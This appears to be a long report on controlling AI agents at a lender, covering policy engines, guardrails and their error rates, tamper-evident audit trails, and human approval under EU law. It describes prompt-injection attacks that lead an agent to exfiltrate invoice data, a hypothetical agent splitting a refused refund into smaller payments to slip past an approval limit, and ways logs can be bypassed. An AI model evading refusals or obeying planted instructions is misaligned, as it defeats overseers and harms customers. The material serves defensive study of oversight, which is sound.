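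The lender's confidentiality duty concerns whether restricted information reaches an outsider, which the order of the agent's actions only roughly indicates. Schneider shows that a monitor of single runs cannot enforce a ban on information flow exactly, only a stricter policy that also rules out some harmless actions. Under the lender's e-mail rule, for example, an agent that has opened a customer's credit file cannot e-mail that customer the branch's opening hours. The lender could make an exception for e-mails to the person the file concerns, but the agent might then include someone else's data in one.

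### Information barriers and fairness

Some requirements apply to everything a system does or could do, and no single run can show whether the system meets them. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a limit on average response time across all runs, which a system can meet even if some responses are slow. Another example is noninterference, a confidentiality policy under which the actions of users with access to secrets must make no difference to what other users see. Checking it requires comparing a run with another in which those actions never took place.

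The barrier between a bank's deal advisers and its traders raises the same difficulty. In a scenario from *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, one agent may read the deal documents and another may message the trading desk. The barrier fails only if information from the documents reaches the traders. Strictly speaking, that depends on whether the second agent would have sent the same message if the documents had been different.

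A bank can label the documents and have the engine stop anything carrying the label from reaching the trading desk. The engine can enforce this during a single run, but only while the label stays with the information. The label can disappear when a model summarises a document or an employee copies a figure from one screen to another. Giving the two agents no shared memory and no way to exchange messages is cruder but easier to check.

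Discrimination in credit also has to be judged by comparing applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the lender, and its agent recommends loans for 600 of the men and 480 of the women. Each refusal may have a plausible reason, and the gap appears only when somebody adds up the results. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* therefore excludes fairness and non-discrimination from the questions that a record of particular events can settle.

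The lender can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and see whether the recommendation changes. It would need to repeat each pair many times, because agents can answer identical requests differently. This test would miss discrimination through facts that correlate with sex, such as part-time work. Comparing men's and women's approval rates across all applicants can reveal that effect, but it does not prove that a gap is unlawful, since differences in income might explain it. A court would have to decide whether such an explanation is good enough.

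A policy engine can enforce a rule that hides the applicant's sex from the agent. This is a sensible precaution, but a first name or part-time work may still reveal the applicant's sex, so the rule does not guarantee compliance as a stricter e-mail rule can.

Blocking more actions can even create discrimination. A safety property that holds for a system still holds when a restriction removes some of the system's possible runs, so adding restrictions is normally safe. Clarkson and Schneider show that this is not always true of hyperproperties. Suppose the lender forbids its agent to recommend loans to anyone without a domestic credit history. The engine enforces the rule perfectly, and the approval rate for recent immigrants falls. The lender should repeat its comparison of approval rates whenever it adds a restriction to its credit process.

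### Guardrails for duties of judgement

The lender can turn part of the ban on misleading statements into structural rules. For example, an interest rate in an e-mail must match the price list, and a refund deadline must match the customer's contract. The usual approach to the rest of the ban is a guardrail.

The simplest guardrails are pattern filters, which search text for fixed expressions such as account numbers or the phrase "guaranteed approval". In *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that checks tool calls inside the operating system, the pattern filter took an average of 7.5 microseconds, while the model-based check took about 358 milliseconds, nearly 50,000 times as long. But a pattern filter cannot recognise that a claim such as "most applicants are accepted" is false.

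Classifiers are statistical models that sort new cases by their resemblance to earlier ones. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a classifier to learn which sequences of actions were normal in past runs. It also runs fixed checks on sensitive values and sends ambiguous cases to a language model. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the combination stopped 94.3% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. But normal actions may still be unlawful. If, for a year, the lender's engine had refused valid claims after 30 days, a classifier trained on that year would treat the refusals as normal.

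Model-based verifiers ask a language model a question about the content. Tiffany and colleagues include them in Sapien for properties that ordinary code cannot check, such as whether an e-mail faithfully summarises a document. The model receives only the values being checked and answers yes or no. The researchers describe this part of the system as best-effort.

A stricter guardrail usually blocks more legitimate work. *Parallax* (2026) reports tests of one guardrail system at two settings. The default setting blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate calls. The strictest setting blocked all 280 attacks, but also 36% of the legitimate calls. The three attacks that the default setting missed were ambiguous actions that the model had classified as harmless, such as sending data to a plausible-looking address. A guardrail may therefore mostly miss cases that people would also find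 hard.

### PolicyGuide: from a written policy to a workflow

Two systems from 2026 use language models both to write the checks and to help apply them. Before launch, *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a model to convert a company's written customer-service policy and the list of available tools into a workflow graph. Each point on the graph is a step, such as identifying the customer or obtaining consent, with a condition that shows when the step is complete. Software checks the graph for errors such as unreachable steps, and the researchers compared each graph with the original policy by hand.

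During a conversation, a second model acts as verifier. Before the agent answers each customer message, the verifier resumes from its last recorded position on the graph, stops at the first incomplete step and sends the agent an instruction for what to do next. The verifier accepts customers' statements about their own choices, but it accepts facts about eligibility only if a tool result confirms them.

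Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect verifier can guarantee that an agent follows a procedure only if the verifier runs before every point where the agent could first go wrong. For example, if a lender has to explain a loan before a customer commits to it, a check on the final tool call comes too late, because the agent may already have skipped the explanation.

In simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, PolicyGuide raised the average share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all four attempts from 42% to 62%. Telecoms improved most, from 19% to 61%, while retail barely changed. This may be because 54% of the telecoms requirements prescribed an order of steps, compared with less than 5% for the other two. Giving the agent the same graph in its prompt, without the verifier, did not help it complete more of the permitted changes.

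The agents sometimes reached the right result without following the required procedure. In 160 telecoms runs, the guided agent reached the right result and followed every required step 56.2% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the unguided agent.

PolicyGuide also does not enforce the policy strictly. It removes the first unauthorised change the agent attempts, but if the agent ignores the advice and immediately tries again, the change goes through. If the verifier breaks down, the agent carries on without it. Kang and colleagues say the system is "not a guarantee" and should not be the only control on high-stakes actions.

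### ActGov: proving properties of the rules

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model help write the rules but not make the final decision. It describes each proposed action by a fixed set of facts, such as whether the task permits the tool, where the recipient's address came from and whether an approval is outstanding. Software reads some of these facts directly from the agent's history. If finding a fact requires understanding text, a language model chooses a value from a short list.

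A language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, examples of harmless tasks and records of earlier failures, not from a company's policy document. Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, then searches for any combination of facts under which the rules would permit something that a predefined security requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Once it finds none, administrators review and freeze the rules, and ordinary code applies them.

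Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models against instructions hidden in e-mails and web pages. On AgentDojo, no attack in the test set succeeded, compared with 3.1–6.9% without a defence. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks, at most 0.7% succeeded, compared with 3.6–11.1%. On AgentDyn without attacks, one model completed as many tasks with ActGov as without it, while another's completion rate fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. When the researchers applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, the second model completed only 10.0% of tasks, although no attacks succeeded. A lender that adds a new product would probably need to develop new rules for it.

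The proof covers the rules but not the facts supplied to them. If the model wrongly reports that an account number in a malicious e-mail came from the customer, a rule that Z3 has checked can still approve the payment. Like AWS's analysis tool, Z3 would miss a consistent but mistaken rule such as the lender's 30-day limit.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

Most of an agent's actions are presumably lawful, so a guardrail's alarms are less reliable than its error rates suggest. Suppose the lender's agent makes 100,000 tool calls, 100 of which break a policy. Suppose also that a guardrail detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless calls, the rate Nian and colleagues report for Aegis on 500 such calls.

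| | Calls | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless calls | 99,900 | 1,199 | 98,701 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,294 | 98,706 |

Only 95 of the 1,294 alarms, or about 7%, are real. If an employee spent five minutes on each alarm, reviewing all 1,294 would take about 108 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

These inputs are uncertain. The 1.2% rate is based on only six calls, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%, or roughly 440 to 2,600 false alarms. The harmless calls were also routine operations, such as database queries and file reads. Judging whether an e-mail is misleading is harder, so the error rate could well be higher. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test, but this does not show that it would detect every violation, because a system with a true detection rate of 94% would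 have about a 5% chance of the same result.

A single accuracy figure can hide the problem. *AgentTrust* (2026), which combines 170 rules with a language model for ambiguous cases, reports 95.0% accuracy on 300 test scenarios. In the lender's example, a guardrail that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate while catching no violations.

A second check can reduce false alarms. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), ordinary code checks every call against a plan for the task, and a reasoning model examines only the calls that the code flags. Suppose a second check like this dismissed 90% of the lender's false alarms but also 5% of the real violations it reviewed. About 120 false alarms and 90 real violations would remain. But missed violations would rise from 5 to about 10, because the second check would dismiss about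 5 and could not recover the 5 that the first check had let through.

### Reasonable care and absolute prohibitions

Whether five missed violations in 100,000 calls are acceptable depends on the duty. Where the law requires reasonable care, as it did in Moffatt's case, an imperfect guardrail can help the lender's defence, because the lender could show that it had tested the guardrail, measured the errors and corrected the causes it found.

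A measured error rate can also count against the lender, because it shows that the lender knew some violations would get through and could more easily foresee the resulting harm. A court could then ask how serious the harm was and what it would have cost to prevent. Five errors about branch opening times are easier to excuse than five false statements about interest that led customers to take out loans. The court could also ask how employees handled the alarms. If they had stopped reading them because most were false, a 95% detection rate would be little evidence of care.

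If a law forbids a disclosure regardless of how much care the lender takes, every disclosure is a breach, however low the guardrail's error rate. An authority might impose a smaller penalty because of the guardrail. For such duties, the lender should rely on a structural rule that is stricter than the law, such as giving the agent that reads restricted files no way to contact outsiders, and accept that the rule will also prevent some lawful actions.

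Depending on the law, a lender may also breach a ban on misleading statements even if it took care to avoid them. The lender cannot write "misleading" as a structural rule, but it can limit what the agent writes. When a customer asks about interest, fees or deadlines, the engine could allow only wording that an employee has reviewed and approved in advance, with figures taken from the lender's own records. The approved wording could still mislead someone.

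## What an audit trail must contain to serve as evidence

To show it took reasonable care, the lender must prove what its agent did, which rules applied and how employees responded. A log designed to find faults may lack some of these facts.

### One log entry for a €250 refund

Take the €250 refund that the policy engine referred to an employee. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose one structured entry per action. It covers what the agent proposed, how the policy engine and any human approver responded, what the software then ran and what changed as a result. It also identifies the data, the code and any delegation behind the action. The lender's entry could look like this:

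| Field | Example | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Service agent 4.2, with its model version | Whether a fault found later in version 4.1 affected this refund |
| Source of the task | Customer 20718, by chat; no other agent involved | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Proposed call | Refund €250 to customer 20718 for the fee of 9 November | Whether the payment matched the proposal |
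| Facts and data class | Fee record, exact version; class "customer financial data" | What the engine relied on, and which data rules applied |
| Policy decision | Rule set 31: above €200, ask a person | Which limit was in force that day |
| Approval | Employee E-112 approved this exact call | Whether the refund complied with the €200 rule |
| Executed call and result | €250 paid, with the bank's reference | Whether the customer received the money |
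| Times | Proposed 14:02, approved 14:09, paid 14:10 | Whether the approval came before the payment |

Some of these fields seem redundant until something goes wrong. The proposed and executed calls are normally identical, but if the customer wrongly received €2,500, an entry with only the executed call could not show whether the agent or the payment software made the mistake. An employee who discovers an unapproved payment at 14:30 may still be able to click "approve", and without the recorded times, this late approval would look valid.

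*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes giving each approval its own entry, with the approver's reasons and any conditions. A separate entry helps when one decision covers many actions, for example when a manager raises the refund limit to €300 for a week after a billing error.

The table leaves out the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude it because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and a model provider's contract may forbid logging it. It is also weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can cite a rule that had no influence on its choice. The policy engine's record of the rule it applied does not have this problem.

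Separate fields also make the trail easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one policy check. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a query on the right field returned just that entry. They designed both the incident and the queries, so a real investigator might see a smaller difference.

### Five conditions for an audit

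Nian and colleagues derive five conditions that must hold for an auditor to reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action. They call these conditions dimensions of auditability, and a log can meet four of them but fail the fifth.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | How the lender's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists a refund but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits refused and repeated attempts |
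| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It has no approval field |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent that paid but not the one that asked it to |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An administrator can edit it without leaving a trace |

A log of completed payments can hide a refusal. Suppose an employee rejects a €250 refund, and the agent then pays €150 and €100 separately. The log would show two ordinary refunds below the limit. An empty approval field can also mislead, because it may mean that nobody approved the refund or that the software failed to record the approval. The lender should have the software write "not required" or "refused" instead of leaving the field blank.

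Without approval data, nobody can tell whether a €250 refund complied, and Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If a field that a policy needs is missing from every step in the record that could supply it, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied, because the decision requires that field and combining all the entries still leaves it out. They say the result is not deep, but it means that one omission in a log's design can make a whole class of rules uncheckable.

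The proposition is slightly too strong for conditional rules. An auditor checking the €200 rule needs the refund amount and, for larger refunds, an approval. If the log has no approval field, the auditor can still see that a €150 refund complied. Passing the proposition's test also doesn't show that every refund can be checked. A log passes if it contains an approval for one refund, but the approval for the next may still be missing. The lender should therefore check each refund's record for missing fields.

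Choosing which fields to record is hardest for rules that do not exist yet. Suppose the lender decides in June that refunds to accounts less than 30 days old need a second approval, and wants to know how often its agent made such refunds in the spring. It can find out only if it still has the account opening dates. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes a more efficient way to apply new rules to old runs. A language model converts each stored run into a short ledger of facts, without being given any policy, and later checks use the ledger instead of the full run. The lender should keep the original runs as well, because a ledger written before a rule exists may omit a fact the rule depends on.

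Nian and colleagues offer only indirect evidence that agent systems fall short of the five conditions. They scanned six open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, 64% of which involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. But a project can have unchecked inputs and still keep a good audit trail, and the researchers call the count a proxy. The count may also include many false alarms, since the scanner placed only 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as probably false, mostly because OpenClaw is designed to treat its extensions as trusted.

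The researchers' evidence that better records are practical comes from Aegis, which intercepts tool calls with little delay. Aegis meets four of the five conditions directly but records only part of the chain of responsibility. The researchers, or overlapping groups of them, built Aegis, the scanner, and a third tool for recovering lost information. They have not yet audited any working system against all five conditions.

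### Detecting changes to the record

Four measures, each added to the one before, make it harder to change an audit trail unnoticed.

The first is append-only storage, which lets software add entries but not change or delete them. It stops ordinary users from altering the log, but an auditor still has to trust whoever administers the storage.

The second is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data. Changing a single character of the data produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes €250 to €150 in entry 42, that entry's hash changes, but entry 43 still contains the old one, so a program that recalculates the chain finds the mismatch.

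A person who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating entry 43 and everything after it. The third measure is a digital signature. The recording software signs entries with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key, so a forger without the secret key cannot produce valid replacements. But the lender holds the key to its own log, so a customer cannot tell from the signatures alone whether the lender rewrote it.

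The fourth measure, anchoring, deals with this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside the lender's control. If the lender later rewrites an earlier entry, the new chain will not produce the hash the outsider holds.

| Measure | What it adds | What can still escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only storage | Blocks ordinary edits and deletions | Changes by an administrator who can bypass it |
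| Hash chain | Exposes edits, deletions and reordering within the log | Changes to the last entry; a complete rewrite from some point on |
| Signatures | Expose a rewrite by anyone without the key | A rewrite by the key's holder |
| Anchoring | Exposes any rewrite of entries before the last anchor | Changes to newer entries |

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested several of these measures by tampering with ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry held its hash. Sealing every 100 entries into a batch with a combined hash exposed those too. Only anchoring detected a forked log, in which the operator keeps two internally consistent versions of events and shows them to different people.

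The tampering test shows that recalculating a hash chain is not enough to confirm that a log is complete. If somebody removes the last ten entries, the remaining chain is still consistent, and an auditor will notice only by comparing it with a later hash or a copy kept elsewhere. Ojewale and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in saying that an auditor can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log.

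These protections add little delay or expense. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the full system typically took about 48 microseconds per entry. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. With batches of that size and one entry per second, only about the last 100 seconds of entries would be unprotected at any time. They consider a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a neutral intermediary beforehand. A lender that knows who its auditor and regulator are could use a commercial timestamping service instead.

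The lender has to start signing early, though. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log cannot show that it was unaltered before the signature. If the lender signs its March entries in June, after a customer complains, it can prove only that nobody has changed them since June.

### Why an intact log can be incomplete or false

These measures protect only the entries that reach the log. If a developer gives the agent a second refund tool that bypasses the recorder, its payments leave no entries and the hash chain remains valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their anchors can reveal a missing batch, but not an action that never entered a batch. The researchers suggest that special hardware could one day prove that the gateway was running approved software, which would make the gateway harder to bypass.

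Until then, the lender can compare the trail with records that the agent's software does not produce. If the bank statement shows 312 refunds and the trail shows 309, three refunds went through a route that the trail does not cover. The lender can likewise check e-mails against the mail server's log, and access to customer files against the database's access log. The comparison works only for actions that leave a trace in another system.

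A log can also preserve a false entry intact. An intruder who takes over the recording software can write false entries with valid hashes and signatures, and anchoring protects only the entries from before the break-in. Even without an intruder, if the lender's database has the wrong date for a fee, the engine may refuse a valid claim, and the trail will accurately show the date the engine received. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) explains that such a record reflects what the system received, not what it should have received.

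Solozobov adds that errors nobody contests are especially hard to find. A customer who disputes a wrong refusal files a complaint, which leads to a review. If the customer gives up, the log entry looks the same as one for a correct refusal.

### From log entries to a legal finding

Even a complete and accurate log may not answer a legal question. Janssen's *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* proposes a test for yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether protected data left the company or whether an employee had authority to approve a payment. A record can answer such a question only if it connects the events to the relevant legal category and contains the relation between them on which the answer depends.

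Suppose the lender moved employee E-112 to another department at noon and withdrew E-112's authority to approve refunds. E-112's approval at 14:09 would still look valid in the log. To check whether it was valid, an auditor needs to know when E-112's authority began and ended, and whether it covered a refund of this size.

The barrier between a bank's deal advisers and its traders needs both conditions. Suppose the log contains two events:

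- At 10:02, the advisers' agent opened document D.
- At 10:15, another agent sent message M to the trading desk.

The bank's rules permitted both actions. An investigator might be suspicious of the timing, but M could be about anything. If the log also shows that D contained confidential information about a takeover and that the trading desk was on the other side of the barrier, the investigator knows the legal categories but still has no evidence that anything in M came from D. If the log instead shows that an agent summarised D and that M drew on the summary, but not what kind of document D was, the investigator can trace the information but cannot tell whether it was confidential. With both additions, the log can establish that information crossed the barrier.

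The bank does not have to attach the legal category at the time. Janssen accepts any equivalent form, so a lawyer could classify D a year later if the log identifies the exact version the agent opened. The link between D and M is harder to reconstruct, because two texts can contain the same figure even if neither came from the other.

It is also easier to prove that the barrier failed than that it held. One recorded link from D to M is enough to show a failure. The absence of a link shows little, because a link can disappear in the same ways as a label on a document. Janssen limits the test to routes the recording software can observe, so to show that the barrier held, the bank would also need evidence that no other route existed.

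Passing the test does not make a record true or the bank's conduct lawful. Janssen also raises the objection that the test could be trivial if ordinary logs already contain the categories and relations, and plans an experiment to examine this. Three groups of specialists in fields such as data protection and auditing would answer the same questions about real enforcement cases. The first would receive a plain action log, the second would also see how information passed between events, and the third would see the legal categories as well. If the first group did as well as the third on questions that depend on relations, the test would be wrong or trivial. Janssen had not recruited participants when the report appeared in July 2026, and does not appear to have published results since. The case for the test so far rests on reasoning from four examples.

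### Agents that delegate to other agents

Suppose the lender's service agent asks a second agent to assess a loan application, and the second agent calls an outside company's credit-scoring service. No single log then contains the whole decision. The service agent's log contains the customer's request and the final recommendation, the second agent's log contains the data it used, and the outside company has whatever record exists of how it calculated the score.

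Solozobov identifies three problems in systems of several cooperating agents. Each decision consists of many smaller ones, the evidence is scattered across logs with different formats, and no single agent clearly determines the result. Solozobov judges that a conventional rule engine produces five of six kinds of evidence about a decision without extra recording software, while a system of cooperating agents produces none in full. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements.

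The logs need to refer to one another. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, an agent that accepts a task records who requested it, the limits of the authority it received, and the hash of the matching entry in the requester's log. An auditor can then follow the loan application from one log to the next, and if someone later changes the requester's entry, its hash will no longer match the recorded one. When the agents belong to different companies, the requester should also sign the delegation so that it cannot later deny having authorised the task.

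Companies may refuse to share their full logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies instead exchange signed references to log entries, with a few harmless details such as the model version. An auditor can then confirm that an entry exists without reading confidential content.

An outside company may not provide even that much. Solozobov notes that a customer cannot make a commercial AI service reveal its internal checks. The lender can record what it sent to the scoring service and what came back, but it needs a contractual right to anything more. It will have more bargaining power before it signs the contract than after a dispute begins.

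Reconstructing missing links afterwards is a poor substitute for recording them at the time. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing. In text produced by teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, a separate measure of attribution reached only 22–24%. The method works only if the signals were added from the start. It can identify which agent wrote a passage, but it can't show who authorised a payment.

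### Showing which step caused the outcome

Linked logs can show every step before a loan was refused without showing which step caused the refusal. Ojewale and colleagues likewise say that an audit trail establishes the order of events, but people still have to work out the causes.

One approach is to rerun the task with a single step changed. If the agent retrieved an outdated income figure, the lender could substitute the correct one and see whether the recommendation changes. But the agent's later choices are partly random, so the result might have changed even without the correction.

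*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how rerunning a task can give a misleading measure of each step's effect. It uses a simple four-step model in which the second step, a retrieval, is decisive and the first has no influence. If every later step makes a fresh random choice in each rerun, the two steps appear to have exactly the same effect, because rerunning the task from the first step also changes the retrieval. Reusing the original random choices correctly gives the first step an effect of zero. Even then, the decisive step also scores zero in about one run in ten because its direct and indirect effects cancel out, so a score of zero does not prove that a step was harmless.

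A rerun of this kind requires much more information than a reconstruction of events does. Mahale lists the source of each random choice, the exact model, the software and hardware that ran it, and the state of any outside data at the time. Recording the source of randomness takes no extra work if engineers plan for it, but they cannot add it later. A lender that rents its model from another company would probably depend on that company for much of this information. The lender would also have to simulate steps with real effects, such as payments. Mahale has tested the method only on artificial examples, and has published a plan for an experiment on a working system but not carried it out.

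The lender can usually issue a refund without knowing which step failed, because it owes the customer the money either way. It has more reason to find the cause when it needs to correct a fault that affects many loan decisions, or when it wants the scoring company to pay for the fault.

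## Human approval as a safeguard and as a record

The audit trail for the €250 refund shows that employee E-112 approved it at 14:09, a minute before the payment, but not whether E-112 first checked that the lender owed the customer the money.

### Pausing and resuming a task

When the policy engine returns "ask a person", the task may have to wait for minutes or hours. In the design by Kaptein and colleagues, the engine saves the execution path, requests a reviewer's decision and then resumes from the saved state. The approval becomes a step in the path, so later rules can take it into account. Because the facts may change while the task waits, the engine should check its rules again before it releases the call. For example, if a colleague refunds the same fee by phone at 14:05, acting on E-112's approval would refund the customer twice.

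An approval can cover a single call, as in Jing's system, or many calls. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that some coding agents offer both one-off approvals and broader permission that lasts for a session or longer. The lender should use one-off approvals for refunds, because a session-long approval could cover later payments that nobody has seen.

The reviewer also needs to see more than the pending action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so an approval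 request with only these details gives the user no reason to refuse. The paper's own approval screen repeats the user's original restriction word for word, shows the exact call, and identifies raw invoice data as the source of the attachment. It takes these facts from the recording software, not from the agent's description.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated in July 2026, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

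- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

The article requires human oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not require a person to approve every action, and only remote biometric identification normally needs confirmation by two people.

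Before the high-risk duties start to apply to the lender's credit recommendations in December 2027, its loan officers will need more than an "approve" button. They will need to know where the agent is unreliable, for example with irregular incomes, see the facts behind each recommendation, and be free to reject it. They will also need to be able to stop the agent and have unfinished applications go to employees instead of being refused by default.

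The duty on automation bias may be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn loan officers not to trust the agent too much, but they may still have no time to disagree with it if the lender sets high daily targets.

### Article 22 GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

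Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to the lender. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

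The EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) made it harder to argue that a human signature is enough to take a decision outside Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

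The judgment bears directly on the outside scoring company that the lender's second agent calls. If the lender refuses nearly everyone with a poor score, the scoring company is making automated decisions. The judgment fits the lender's own agent less closely. The Court was partly concerned that applicants would get no explanation if scoring didn't count as a decision, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The lender controls both the recommendation and the signature, so it can't claim that another company produced the recommendation by a method it doesn't know.

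The main question about the agent's recommendations is therefore whether the loan officer really takes part in the decision. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view but offers no legal interpretation. It treats a process as automated in effect when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. The paper cites an audit that found police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That percentage alone doesn't show whether the system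 is usually right or officers rarely question it.

### Seventy-two seconds per approval

Suppose one employee receives 400 approval requests in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, that leaves 72 seconds for each. This may be enough time to compare a refund with a fee record, but not to read a credit file. If each file takes ten minutes, reviewing 400 credit recommendations would take about 67 hours, which would require more than eight people working all day.

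Extra time may not help if reviewers don't use it. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions using one of four approval screens. Half of the decisions were about harmful actions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
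| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers clearly approved fewer harmful actions when they had more information. Whether rearranging that information helped is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two screens favoured the new one by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Half the actions shown to the volunteers were harmful, which gave them more reason to stay alert than an employee who sees one bad refund a week would have.

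Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on a much larger test, with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's programming agent. The researchers replaced one permission prompt in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

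Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose. Real users approved 97% of prompts, though most of those were probably for safe commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, most often because users had turned on automatic approval.

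People outside software also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who judged every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time, averaging about eight seconds per decision. Another group first set its own rules, choosing "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked, this group approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions.

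The two groups are not fully comparable, because the second group saw only the prompts that its rules produced, and Yan added people to it after random assignment ended. One of the seven actions, calling the airport to confirm a flight, was fairly harmless. Without it, the approval rates fall to about 32% and 61%. Participants reported feeling in control whichever system they used, so the lender would learn little about the quality of its reviews from a staff survey.

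The closest evidence on credit comes from Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In their experiment, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI system. The professionals were just as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), which is part of the Centre. An earlier summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024) said that they had largely ignored the advice. Simple deference therefore doesn't explain the result, because the professionals often disagreed with the AI, but no more often when it was biased. A lender whose loan officers frequently override the agent can't assume that they are correcting its mistakes.

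### Evidence that a review was real

Naming the reviewer is not enough. In the record format that *Agentic process evidence* proposes, the reviewer field is optional, and the sample entry has the same person as owner and reviewer of the work. For a credit decision, the lender would need to record more:

| What to record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Information displayed | The credit file, the recommendation and its reasons, in the versions shown | Whether the officer could have noticed the error |
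| Time | Request at 10:02, file opened at 10:05, decision at 10:16, deadline at 12:00 | Whether there was time to examine the file |
| Alternatives and authority | Approve, refuse, offer less, ask for documents; no manager's consent needed | Whether the officer could disagree |
| The officer's own view | "Approve", entered before the recommendation appeared | Whether the recommendation changed the officer's mind |
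| Refusals and overrides | Rates for each officer and type of case, with later checks of who was right | Whether review changes outcomes, and for the better |

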